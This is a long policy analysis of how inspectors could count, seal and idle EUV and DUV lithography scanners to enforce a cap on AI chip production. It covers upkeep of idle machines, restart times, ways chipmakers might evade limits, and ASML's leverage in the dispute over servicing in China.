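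A count of scanners must be far more exact than a count of centrifuges, because ten uncounted scanners could support about a million Rubins a year. Those chips would fill roughly three gigawatts of data centres, more than the two gigawatts that Patel thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A hidden scanner would need a factory around it, though, and *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today. The more likely danger is an extra scanner in a factory that inspectors already know about.

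The least certain term is P. ASML's current EUV model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. Ratings are a poor guide to factory output, partly because many layers need more light than the rating assumes, which slows the machine. Past output was lower than either figure. SemiWiki reports that EUV scanners had exposed about 70 million wafers by early 2022. Given the quarterly shipments in ASML's slides, that is about 23,000 passes per machine per month, though those machines were older and slower, and some had only just arrived.

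### How many scanners a cut would idle

Suppose an agreement halved the output of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month. If AI takes 60 percent of them, as Chiam and colleagues expect for 2026, that is 80,000 wafers a month, and printing them requires

80,000 × 20 ÷ 49,000 = 33 scanners

Adding memory and older logic in Patel's proportions brings the total to about 59 EUV scanners. Halving AI output would therefore idle about 30, fewer than one in ten of all those delivered. Around 16 would be at TSMC and most of the rest at the memory makers.

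The estimate is probably low because it omits TSMC's expansion during the year and the main logic of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which belong to an older generation and still outsell Rubin in 2026. The value of P matters even more. The same cut would idle about 10 scanners at the rated speed and about 63 at the average speed of the early machines. Negotiators could not set a fair number from public figures and would need the factories' production records.

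The baseline year could matter as much as the size of the cut. In 2025 the four designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers. At 10 to 20 EUV passes per wafer, that took 7 to 14 scanners, not counting those used for memory. An agreement that returned AI chip production to its 2025 level would idle more than half of the 33 scanners in the example.

### Getting more from the remaining machines

The fourth premise is fragile because so few machines are in storage that small gains in the output of other scanners could cancel the cut. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says in the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that upgrades give customers extra capacity quickly and without more floor space. ASML also plans a new model for 2027 that prints 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, a gain of 13 percent. If upgrades achieved the same gain on 300 running scanners, they would add the equivalent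 of 39 machines, more than the 30 under seal.

Chipmakers can also raise output without changing their scanners. Removing one EUV pass from a 20-pass process lets the same machines print about 5 percent more wafers. TSMC has moved customers from its first 3-nanometre process to one with far fewer EUV layers. It is also shifting some steps to other factories, and Chiam and colleagues expect its 3-nanometre lines to run above their nominal capacity in late 2026.

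A larger gain may come from High-NA scanners. With today's six-inch masks, these machines print only half the usual area at a time, so makers of large chips must stitch two exposures together. In September 2026 ASML and TSMC launched an initiative to double the masks' width to 12 inches, and Samsung and Intel joined it. Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help* quotes ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, who expects productivity to rise by 40 percent if the industry succeeds.

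That gain is years away. ASML (2026) aims to have a pilot line for the masks by 2031 and production-ready scanners by 2033, while TSMC intends to start using High-NA in volume in 2030. A 40 percent gain on the ten machines now running would be equivalent to adding only four machines. The gain would matter much more if a cap lasted into the 2030s, when chipmakers may own many High-NA scanners.

Inspectors who only counted machines would miss all of these gains, because N stays the same while P rises or L falls. They would also have to count finished wafers. ASML's records of the upgrades it sells would help but would be incomplete. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese chipmakers have upgraded older DUV machines through the grey market.

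### New deliveries

At ASML's 2026 rate, new deliveries would replace 30 sealed scanners in less than six months. The company plans to raise EUV capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is studying another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. Patel had expected it to reach only slightly more than 100 by the end of the decade. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that even these increases would not meet demand. Sealed storage would mean little unless the agreement also limited deliveries, just as Iran's stored centrifuges lost much of their importance once Iran was installing new ones.

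Inspectors could detect new EUV scanners by counting machines. Patel describes how ASML takes each one apart, ships it on many planes and spends months reassembling and testing it at the customer's factory. Inspectors would also need to record each scanner's model. Patel says that EUV scanners have more than doubled in capability since the early ones. If an agreement let owners replace worn-out machines one for one, as Iran could with its IR-1s, a party could increase its capacity without changing the count.

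### DUV in place of EUV

A party short of EUV scanners could use repeated DUV exposures instead, as Chinese manufacturers already have. ASML has acknowledged that its advanced immersion machines could make 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips this way, and possibly 3-nanometre ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that the method spoils too many chips to be economically sustainable. But a cap would make AI chips scarcer and more valuable, and a government that wanted them for strategic reasons might accept the losses.

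ASML's 2027 immersion scanners are rated at 330 wafers an hour. If each of the 20 EUV passes took three immersion exposures, the formula gives a rough estimate that about two of these scanners could do the work of one current EUV scanner, before allowing for the extra spoiled chips. At that ratio, ASML's yearly output of 130 immersion scanners could replace about 60 EUV scanners.

Another option is to make older, simpler chips. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Dylan Patel, suggested using 7-nanometre factories, since the first Blackwells were only about three times faster than Nvidia's chips of that generation at the same kind of arithmetic. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because AI models run on hundreds of chips at once and lose time whenever data passes between them. By his estimate, Blackwell performs about 20 times better than its predecessor, Hopper, on some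 tasks.

Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing, though, so the gap between them is due to design. Dylan Patel thinks engineers could carry some but not all of the improvements over to a new 7-nanometre chip. He considers a large-scale return to 7 nanometres unlikely, but possible if demand for computing becomes extreme enough.

Counting EUV scanners would not detect this substitution. Counting immersion machines would show how much capacity a party had but not what it was printing, because the same scanners make chips for phones and cars. Inspectors would therefore have to count AI chips as they left the factory. China's stock of immersion scanners may grow. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that a congressman said ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as autumn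 2026.

### Scanners made in China

In March 2026, all of China's 7-nanometre and 14-nanometre production still relied on ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel. He is confident that China will make DUV scanners entirely by itself by 2030. He thinks it could be building about 100 a year by then, but calls this "a shot in the dark", since some Chinese firms still buy parts such as lenses from Japan.

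Patel also expects China to have working EUV scanners by 2030, but not to mass-produce them by then. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to reach mass production. China could be faster because it knows the approach works, or slower because it has to replace ASML's network of specialised suppliers.

Scanners built in China would not appear in ASML's sales records, which would otherwise be the best check on a party's declaration. To keep the count complete, inspectors would have to monitor the factories that make scanners and their most difficult parts, as the IAEA did with Iran's rotor workshops. If they lost access, they would lose the count, as the IAEA did in Iran. Counting wafers and chips at known chip factories would reveal Chinese scanners installed there, but not those at undeclared factories.

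### Chips made before the cap

A party could also prepare by stockpiling. Chinese companies did so before the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2024. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that December. Large inventories can also build up without such a plan. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI links to delays in getting permission to sell them to China.

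Counting scanners or wafers would not reveal chips finished before the cap took effect. Inspectors would have to look for those chips in warehouses and data centres, and public records would only partly help. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

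## What it takes to idle a scanner without ruining it

In 2019 Iran returned centrifuges to use within only weeks, after they had been stored in Hall B for more than three and a half years. A stored centrifuge needs little more than a dry place, but an idle scanner may need electricity, purified gas and regular visits from technicians, because even a film of dirt a few nanometres thick on its optics weakens the light it prints with.

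The upkeep an idle scanner needs depends on how far the owner shuts it down. The owner could stop printing but leave the power on, switch the scanner off where it stands, or take it apart and pack it in crates. Each further step saves power but delays a restart and removes some of the protection that keeps the machine clean and aligned.

### Why EUV mirrors need protection

Carbon is the main contaminant on EUV mirrors. According to *Characterization of carbon contamination under ion and hot atom bombardment* (2014), a carbon film reduces a mirror's reflectivity by about 1 percent per nanometre. The losses compound from mirror to mirror, so one nanometre of carbon on each of ten mirrors would remove almost a tenth of the light.

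A scanner cleans its own mirrors while it runs. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021), a paper by ASML engineers and their co-authors, describes the process. The machine contains hydrogen at about 5 pascals, roughly a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and the EUV light turns some of it into a highly reactive plasma. The reactive hydrogen combines with carbon and stray tin on the mirrors to form gases, which the pumps remove.

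But the light also causes much of the contamination. It breaks down traces of oil and solvent vapour, which leave carbon on the mirrors, and helps water vapour oxidise the mirrors. When the light goes off, both this damage and the cleaning stop. Stray molecules can still settle on the mirrors, and the light would act on them when the scanner restarted.

It is therefore uncertain how long EUV mirrors would last in the dark. *Dynamics of H atoms surface recombination in low-temperature plasma* (2022) puts the required lifetime of a scanner's projection mirrors at up to about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years of continuous use. That target is for mirrors in a working machine, so it is of little use for estimating shelf life. If the light causes most of the damage, idle mirrors could last much longer. Technicians might also be able to clean them without EUV light, since a hot filament can produce reactive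 hydrogen too.

### An EUV scanner with the power on

The gentlest way to idle an EUV scanner is to turn off its light source and leave everything else running. The pumps and hydrogen flow keep the mirror chamber clean, cooling water keeps the temperature steady, and the control system keeps tracking the moving tables, called stages, that carry the mask and wafer.

Idling a scanner without ruining it takes a lot of electricity. In ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024), an engineer recalls an estimate from about 2017 that an EUV scanner and its supporting equipment needed around 1.3 megawatts, much of it for cooling and handling hydrogen. Bits&Chips' *Shining brighter* cites an estimate by the consultancy TechInsights of up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.2 megawatts. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass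 for its current model in 2025, or a little over 1.2 megawatts at the rated speed.

Chipmakers have begun to reduce this consumption when they do not need a scanner's full output. TSMC and its suppliers developed a programme that cuts an EUV machine's power draw by 44 percent at a given moment, and TSMC began introducing it at three of its factories in September 2025. TSMC expects it to save 8 percent of each machine's energy over a year, which suggests that the machines spend less than a fifth of their time in power-saving mode.

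A scanner that stayed in this reduced-power mode all year, drawing the remaining 56 percent, would use about 5.7 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $570,000, less than 0.2 percent of the machine's reported price. Powering the 30 surplus scanners in the earlier example would cost about $17 million a year, more than the IAEA estimated for all its extra work in Iran. TSMC presumably needs its machines ready to print again at short notice, so owners could probably spend less during a long shutdown.

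The supporting equipment also wears out. Edwards, which makes vacuum pumps, advises chipmakers to service them while the scanner is down for its own maintenance, because a pump failure can stop production. A failure on an idle scanner would not interrupt production, but technicians would have to repair the pump before leaks raised the pressure and contaminants built up.

### The tin source

The light source does not tolerate long pauses well. Its droplet generator holds molten tin and forces it through a fine nozzle. *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator* (Tu, Chang et al., 2021), a TSMC patent, describes weekly maintenance in which the generator takes several hours to cool to room temperature and heat up again. The nozzle is more likely to clog if it gets too cold, and oxygen and moisture can damage it while the generator is open.

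Another TSMC patent, *Droplet generator and method of servicing a photolithographic tool* (2022), avoids some of these problems by keeping the nozzle at about 250°C during servicing, just above the melting point of tin. The heater runs on a backup power supply. If the generator cools down, technicians may have to recalibrate it, because temperature changes affect the droplets.

Both patents deal with interruptions of hours. For a pause of months or years, an owner would probably do better to remove the generator and install a new one before restarting. Factories already replace generators during normal maintenance, so a clogged nozzle would not ruin the scanner.

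The collector, the large mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma, is replaceable too. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* says ASML's sources typically run for well over a year before the collector needs changing. An idle source produces no new tin debris, so the collector should last longer in calendar time. But some tin may still reach it. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) notes that tin on the chamber walls can fall or drip onto the collector, and technicians may have to remove the mirror to clean off thick deposits.

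### An EUV scanner switched off in place

Switching everything off saves electricity but stops the mirror chamber's pumps and hydrogen flow. The owner could then seal the chamber under vacuum, though air would slowly leak in, or fill it with a clean, dry gas.

Pfeiffer Vacuum's *Venting*, a general guide for vacuum equipment users, recommends venting chambers with dry nitrogen because ordinary air carries water vapour and solvents that stick to the chamber walls and come off slowly when the pumps restart. The longer a chamber stays open, the more water gets in.

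Water is especially troublesome in an EUV scanner. The standard remedy is to bake the chamber, but *Creating a Controlled Gas Environment for Lifetime Testing of EUV Optics* (Huijser, van Putten and van der Lans, 2019) explains that EUV machines cannot be baked out after installation, which makes it hard to reduce the water and hydrocarbons that their surfaces release. An owner who let damp air into the chamber might spend a long time pumping the water out, and any left behind could oxidise the mirrors once the light came back on.

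Temperature also matters because a metre of steel lengthens by about 12,000 nanometres for every degree it warms, thousands of times the misalignment that an advanced chip can tolerate. Designers use materials that barely expand for the most sensitive parts, and the other parts return to their original size when the original temperature is restored. Cooling therefore doesn't necessarily damage a scanner, but its stages, mirrors and sensors may settle in slightly different positions, and technicians would have to measure and correct the errors before it could print accurately.

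Electronics can usually survive a few years without power, although backup batteries run down and some components deteriorate. The owner can keep copies of the software and calibration data. Obsolescence may be a bigger problem, because after several years a sealed scanner might have control boards that nobody makes any more, or software that no longer works with the factory's other systems. The owner would want to install updates during storage, and inspectors would have to make sure that these did not also raise the scanner's output.

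### An EUV scanner in crates

A crated scanner would be the closest equivalent to the centrifuges in Hall B. It would not need 1.3 megawatts of power, and inspectors could count and seal the crates much as the IAEA sealed containers.

ASML takes EUV scanners apart to deliver them, which shows that the modules can survive being packed and flown, but not that they can survive years in a warehouse. Moisture can get through packaging, rubber seals harden with age, and someone would have to check that the air around the optics stayed clean and dry. Taking an installed scanner apart also exposes clean surfaces to contamination and disturbs its alignment, and rebuilding it carries the same risks.

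Crating a surplus scanner would free expensive factory space, which many chipmakers would welcome. But they could use the space for another scanner, perhaps a newer and faster one. Leaving the surplus machine in place would at least keep a replacement out of that spot.

### How DUV scanners differ

DUV scanners should be easier to idle because their light can travel through gas and glass. They do not need a vacuum, but they need very clean gas around the lenses. According to Semiconductor Digest, condensation on a lens and contamination beneath it can reduce the light that reaches the wafer, and cleaning the lens is costly and takes the scanner out of production.

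A clean scanner might need little gas to stay clean. *Lithographic apparatus and device manufacturing method*, an ASML patent application (Teunissen, Van der Net and Lock, 2004), describes flushing a newly installed scanner with 1,000 to 2,000 litres of gas a minute. Once contamination has fallen far enough, the flow can drop below 100 litres an hour, preferably to about 60. At 60 litres an hour, a scanner would use about 526,000 litres a year, which the initial flush would use in less than nine hours.

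The inventors designed the system partly for 157-nanometre light, which air absorbs much more strongly than the 193-nanometre light of today's most advanced DUV scanners, so their figures are only a rough guide. They note that in some cases the gas must keep flowing even when the scanner is not operating. They also list switching the machine off among the events that may contaminate it, after which the flow should increase. An owner could probably shut down most of a DUV scanner and protect its lenses with a small flow of gas. The gas would need to stay at a steady temperature, because the projection lens is particularly sensitive to temperature changes. The patent application describes a heat exchanger that keeps the gas within one degree of the target.

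DUV lasers produce light from a gas mixture containing fluorine, which slowly reacts with the inside of the laser chamber, so technicians would have to replace the gas before restarting and perhaps during a long pause. Some of the laser's optics also need protection. The patent *Gas Purge Systems for a Laser Source* describes a system that surrounds optical parts with nitrogen at below atmospheric pressure. Technicians would also have to drain and dry the parts of an immersion scanner that carry water, since standing water can leave residues and allow bacteria to grow.

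There is better evidence that DUV scanners can survive dismantling, because chipmakers regularly buy and sell used ones. But these sales do not show how long the machines can stay in crates, and a buyer may accept a loss of accuracy that the original owner would not.

### Removing a part instead

An owner could also disable a scanner while keeping it in good condition, by storing an essential part somewhere else.

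The part taken out to idle a scanner should be essential for printing, and technicians should be able to remove it without opening the mirror chamber. The chipmaker should have no spare. The chipmaker could take the same part from a working scanner, but would gain nothing because that scanner would then stop.

| Part | What refitting involves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator (EUV) | Installing it, heating the tin and perhaps recalibrating the droplets | Factories replace it routinely and are likely to have spares |
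| Collector (EUV) | Opening the source and swapping the mirror | It is a consumable, so spares exist |
| Drive laser (EUV) | Reconnecting it and aiming its pulses at the tin droplets | It is large, and the owner may have spare modules |
| Laser (DUV) | Reconnecting it, refilling its gas and adjusting the beam | The owner might find a used one |
| Projection mirrors or lens | Installing, cleaning and realigning the scanner's most precise optics | Removing them could ruin them |

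Maintenance improvements can weaken this kind of restraint. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports that ASML hoped to cut the time for a collector swap from just over a day to less than eight hours. Faster swaps would help chipmakers, but they would also make it quicker to restore a scanner that had been idled under an agreement by removing its collector.

The drive laser looks like the best part of an EUV scanner to remove or seal. The scanner can't produce EUV light without the laser, whose main pulse has a power of more than 20 kilowatts, according to van de Kerkhof and colleagues. *Droplet generator and method of servicing a photolithographic tool* describes a layout with the laser on the floor below the clean room, so technicians could remove it, or inspectors could seal it off, while the scanner above stayed under vacuum. To refit it, technicians would have to restore the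 beam path and time the pulses to hit droplets less than a tenth of a millimetre across.

An agreement would have to count spare lasers too, since a chipmaker could keep one back, as Iran did with duplicate tubes for its Arak reactor. ASML's delivery and service records should make it harder to hoard spares secretly, but a chipmaker could still assemble a laser from parts bought for repairs.

### Technicians in the sealed area

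Iran had few routine reasons to take anything out of Hall B except to replace failed centrifuges. With a powered scanner, people would have to enter the sealed area throughout the year to service pumps, change filters, repair leaks and respond to alarms. They would not need to refill the tin each week if the source were idle.

Any of these visits could be used to prepare secretly for a restart. A technician who came to repair a pump could also fit a new droplet generator or bring back a missing part. Inspectors would have to know the machine well enough to distinguish maintenance from restart work, or rely on ASML's engineers to do so. They could also monitor the scanner's power draw, which by TSMC's figures would rise by nearly 80 percent when it returned from power-saving mode to full operation.

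Restricting visits too tightly could also delay repairs. If the mirrors deteriorated as a result, the owner could hold inspectors responsible for ruining a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Storing scanners in crates would avoid most of these visits and be the easiest arrangement to inspect, but it may also be the one owners trust least.

### What chipmakers have done with idle machines

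When GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, abandoned its plans for 7-nanometre chips in August 2018, it had two unused EUV scanners at its factory in Malta, New York, according to *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018). The company had not decided what to do with them and planned to consult ASML. Shilov and Cutress thought it could keep them for making prototypes, but doubted that this was wise without large-scale production, because the scanners needed special treatment.

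GlobalFoundries apparently did not keep its two scanners. According to a reader's comment on AnandTech, its chief executive later said that the company had sold one and returned the other to ASML for a reduced sum. The evidence is thin, but giving up the machines would make sense for a company that no longer had a use for them. A chipmaker that expected a cap to end would have more reason to pay for their upkeep.

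The chip downturn that began in 2022 might have provided a closer parallel. That September, Goldenwainchip's *Slow down the expansion progress* (2022) relayed reports that TSMC planned to switch off some EUV scanners at the end of the year because demand was falling and the machines used a lot of power. TSMC declined to comment on what it called market rumours. Even if accurate, the reports do not show whether TSMC carried out the plan, how far it shut the machines down or what condition they were in afterwards.

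Three traders told the Financial Times that the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix had been storing used chipmaking machines in warehouses since 2022 instead of selling them, according to Mobile World Live. The companies reportedly feared that the machines would end up in China and cause trouble with the American government over its export controls. In The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*, Samsung said that it followed American export rules, while SK Hynix declined to comment.

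The Korean case suggests that chipmakers will put equipment in storage when a government makes selling it risky. But these were used machines that the companies had already taken out of production, so storing them led to little lost output. It is also unclear from the reports, which cover chipmaking equipment in general, whether the stored machines included scanners or whether anyone had tried to run them again.

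## How quickly a sealed scanner could be making chips again

The restart time *R* of a sealed scanner depends on whether the owner kept it powered, switched it off in place or packed it in crates. There seems to be no public record of anyone returning an EUV scanner to production after years of idleness. The best evidence comes from new scanners, which arrive in pieces, and from chip plants that restarted after earthquakes and power cuts.

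However a scanner was stored, the last step in restarting it is requalification, the tests that show it prints accurately enough for production. Technicians print test patterns and measure overlay, which is how accurately each layer lines up with the one below. A plant may print a wafer's layers on different scanners, so the restarted machine also has to match the small distortions of the others. Otherwise, layers printed on different machines will be misaligned, even if each machine works well by itself.

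### A scanner that kept its power

A scanner is easiest to restart if the owner turned off only the light source. Technicians would fit a new droplet generator, melt the tin, aim the laser and let the hydrogen plasma clean the mirrors. Much of this is routine, so restoring the light would probably take two days to a week.

The earthquake that hit Taiwan on 3 April 2024 shows how fast a plant can recover if the power stays on. TrendForce reports that TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment working again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. The EUV scanners were undamaged. Chen and Lin's *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24* puts the company's loss after insurance at about $92 million. Lithography machines took longer to recover than other equipment because suppliers had to help calibrate them, according to industry insiders cited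 in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake*.

Those scanners had been printing chips until the earthquake. A scanner that had been in storage for years would need more thorough checks, and one to three weeks is a reasonable estimate for calibration and requalification. That gives a restart time of one to four weeks.

### A scanner switched off in place

If the owner cut the power, technicians would first have to restore the cooling, pump out the mirror chamber and wait for the temperature to settle. The well-documented cases of plants losing power for a long time involve older factories without EUV scanners, so they are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of how long a cold restart takes.

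The chipmaker NXP normally takes about a week to idle one of its two plants in Austin, Texas, for scheduled maintenance, and two more weeks to restart it. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off both plants' power, gas and water, and NXP had to stop production without this preparation. The utilities returned late that month. NXP then had to test just under 1,000 machines in each plant, which took many days to power up and several more to show they were ready for production. Cold had also burst pipes in the air-handling system, and workers had to cut through the roof to replace the damaged units. In mid-March NXP was still checking that the buildings were safe.

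Samsung's plant in the same city got its power back on 20 February, but production didn't return to near normal until late March, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. SamMobile reports that the plant was at 90 percent of capacity by the end of March. The stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung $270 million to $360 million, according to DCD.

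Recovery took longer at the Naka factory of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, which was damaged in the earthquake of 11 March 2011. According to Evertiq, the company first aimed to resume some production in July, and more than 2,000 workers from outside firms came to help. Renesas began test production on 23 April, six weeks after the earthquake, and planned to start production wafers on one line on 1 June and on the other on 6 June (Renesas 2011). By 10 June it had resumed mass production on both lines.

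Unlike planned storage, an unplanned stop ruins wafers, and sudden cold or shaking can break equipment that an orderly shutdown would protect. But restarting after a power cut is easier in other ways, because the staff still know their machines, the calibration data are days old and the parts are still on sale. A scanner that has been off for five years may have aged parts, and there may be nobody on site who has run it. The rest of the plant may also have changed its processes, so technicians would have to match the scanner to different machines.

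Restoring the vacuum and light would take an estimated two to six weeks, and calibration and requalification another two to six, for a total restart time of one to three months. The restart could take much longer if damp air had reached the mirrors or an important part was no longer available.

### A scanner in crates

Reassembling a crated scanner would be much like installing a new one. Intel's first High-NA scanner arrived in more than 250 crates. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reports that 250 ASML and Intel engineers would need about six months to install it, and would then have to calibrate it. A later Tom's Hardware article gives six months for installation and calibration together. Intel's scanner was the first commercial machine of its type, so a familiar model should take less time and fewer people.

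The Japanese company Rapidus was faster with a more ordinary EUV scanner. The machine arrived in December 2024 and made its first successful exposure on 1 April 2025, according to TrendForce. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said nobody had done this within three months of delivery before. But a first exposure shows only that the scanner can print a pattern, not that it can print thousands of wafers accurately.

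Two later High-NA installations show how long the remaining work takes. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the first production model was being installed in July 2025, almost certainly at Intel. By mid-December, Intel had finished acceptance testing, in which the customer checks that a new machine meets its contract. The scanner had to process 175 wafers an hour with an overlay accuracy of 0.7 nanometres, according to *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025). The Belgian research centre imec received the same model in March 2026 and expected to have it fully qualified by the fourth quarter (Silicon Saxony, 2026).

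A machine that has passed acceptance may still not be ready for mass production. *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (van Gerven, February 2026) reported that chipmakers would need another two to three years to use High-NA scanners in volume. A sealed scanner of an older type should not need most of that time, because its owner has already developed the manufacturing process that uses it.

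Based on these cases, a crated scanner would need about three to six months to reach its first exposure and two to three more to qualify for production, for a total of five to nine months. The owner could shorten this if the crates were already at the plant and the original crew was still available.

A crated scanner also saves its owner the time it takes to build a new one. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build and test an EUV scanner from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, and that it is nearly sold out for 2027. If deliveries continued under a cap, using a crated scanner instead of ordering a new one would save about four or five months of building, plus the wait for a free production slot. Installation would take about as long either way.

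### From a working scanner to a finished chip

A wafer needs weeks of processing after it enters the plant. *Samsung Lost More than $268 Million During Power Shutdown in Texas*, a press report copied on the blog Stare Into The Lights My Pretties, says that a batch can take 45 to 60 days. After the earthquake, Renesas expected to take about three months from starting its first production wafers to shipping the first products. *Rapidus showcases 2nm chip prototypes, eying 2027 mass production*, by Chiang and Wang, says that Rapidus started its trial line for 2-nanometre chips in April 2025 and that the chips passed initial tests on 10 July, at most about 100 days later. Two to three and a half months is therefore a plausible range for advanced chips.

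The chipmaker must then package the processor with high-bandwidth memory and test the result, which takes one to two months by a rough estimate. This step also depends on memory makers having enough memory, either in stock or made with scanners they restarted at the same time.

| Stage | Power on | Switched off in place | In crates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the seal | Seconds | Seconds | Seconds | Design of the seal |
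| Moving and reassembly | None | None | 3–6 months, including first exposure | Installation of new scanners |
| Vacuum and light source | 2–7 days | 2–6 weeks | Included above | Estimate |
| Calibration and requalification | 1–3 weeks | 2–6 weeks | 2–3 months | Estimate, guided by plant recoveries and new scanners |
| **Restart time *R*** | **1–4 weeks** | **1–3 months** | **5–9 months** | Sum |
| Wafers through the plant | 2–3.5 months | 2–3.5 months | 2–3.5 months | Renesas, Rapidus and a press report |
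| Packaging with memory | 1–2 months | 1–2 months | 1–2 months | Estimate |
| **Time to first extra chips** | **3–6.5 months** | **4–8.5 months** | **8–14.5 months** | Sum |

An owner could shorten the wafer stage by starting extra wafers before breaking any seals. It could print their first layers on the scanners it was allowed to run, then stockpile the half-finished wafers until the sealed machines were ready. Inspectors who counted only finished wafers would miss this preparation.

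The owner would also need enough etching, coating and measuring machines to keep up with the restarted scanners. Rapidus had connected more than 200 pieces of equipment at its pilot plant by June 2025, according to Design & Reuse. If a chipmaker had sold its surplus equipment or filled the space with something else, restarting the scanners would add little output until it replaced what was missing.

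### Engineers, parts and software

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML keeps full-time staff at chip plants to maintain and calibrate its scanners and replace parts. When a scanner breaks down, ASML engineers work on it at the plant while a specialist studies its data remotely. Restarting a scanner after years in storage would probably require more of ASML's help than an ordinary repair.

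Some customers depend on ASML less than others. According to a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral, ASML offers joint service contracts that let customers such as TSMC do some of the routine maintenance and gain access to their machines' systems. TSMC could perhaps restart a powered scanner with its own staff and spare parts, but it would find it much harder to reassemble a crated one alone. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without spares from ASML.

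ASML may also be able to disable EUV scanners remotely. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reports, citing anonymous sources, that ASML reassured Dutch officials it could do so. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar on CNN, saying that an invasion would leave TSMC's factory "non-operable".

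How useful the shut-off would be under a cap depends on how it works, which the article does not explain. If ASML has to send a command, an owner could block it by disconnecting the scanner from the network before breaking the seal. Disconnecting would not help if the scanner needs regular permission from ASML to keep running. The reported shut-off applies only to EUV machines, so it would not stop an owner from making AI chips with DUV scanners.

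### What the dispute over China shows

The United States has tried to use China's dependence on ASML since at least April 2024, when *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government to end the servicing of sensitive machines that Chinese companies had bought before export controls took effect. The Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to service these machines, while American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced plants.

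In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The dispute was still open on 5 December, when The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress.

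Nobody knows how long China's scanners would last without ASML. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the machines in China's most advanced plants could fail within a year, but it also gives reasons they might last longer. Most of ASML's field engineers in China are local and could join the chipmakers if ASML left. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of some parts, and the Chinese firm RSLaser might be able to replace the lasers in DUV scanners. Still, ChinaTalk considers lithography equipment the hardest for China to replace, and thinks losing ASML's machines could end Chinese production of advanced chips for some years.

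A ban on servicing would therefore be a slow response to a breach. Governments would have to agree on it first, and the owner could then keep making chips until its machines failed. The owner could delay those failures by hoarding parts or taking them from the scanners it needed least.

### Whom the dependence would bind

The threat of losing ASML's support should work best on a state outside the countries that control the company and its suppliers. China is the obvious example, but it has no EUV scanners to seal. Most surplus EUV machines would belong to companies in friendly countries, so the Dutch government would have to act against its own partners to carry out the threat. It would also have to accept losses for ASML, whose largest EUV customer is TSMC.

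The reported shut-off plan does not show that the Netherlands would do this. It is meant to keep an invader from using TSMC's scanners, and TSMC seems to support that aim. Under a cap, ASML might have to disable machines against the wishes of their owner and the owner's government, and there is no sign that it has ever done so.

If the United States broke the cap, it could threaten to cut off the American technology in ASML's machines unless ASML kept scanners in the United States running. Congress hopes to use the same dependence on American technology to impose its rules on servicing in China. The Netherlands could forbid ASML to comply, but it would then be risking the company's future to enforce the agreement.

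European governments resisted this kind of pressure in 1982, but they were protecting a project they wanted. According to ChinaTalk, President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. The Dutch are now similarly protecting ASML's business in China. Enforcing a cap would require European governments to stop profitable work, so the pipeline case offers little reassurance.

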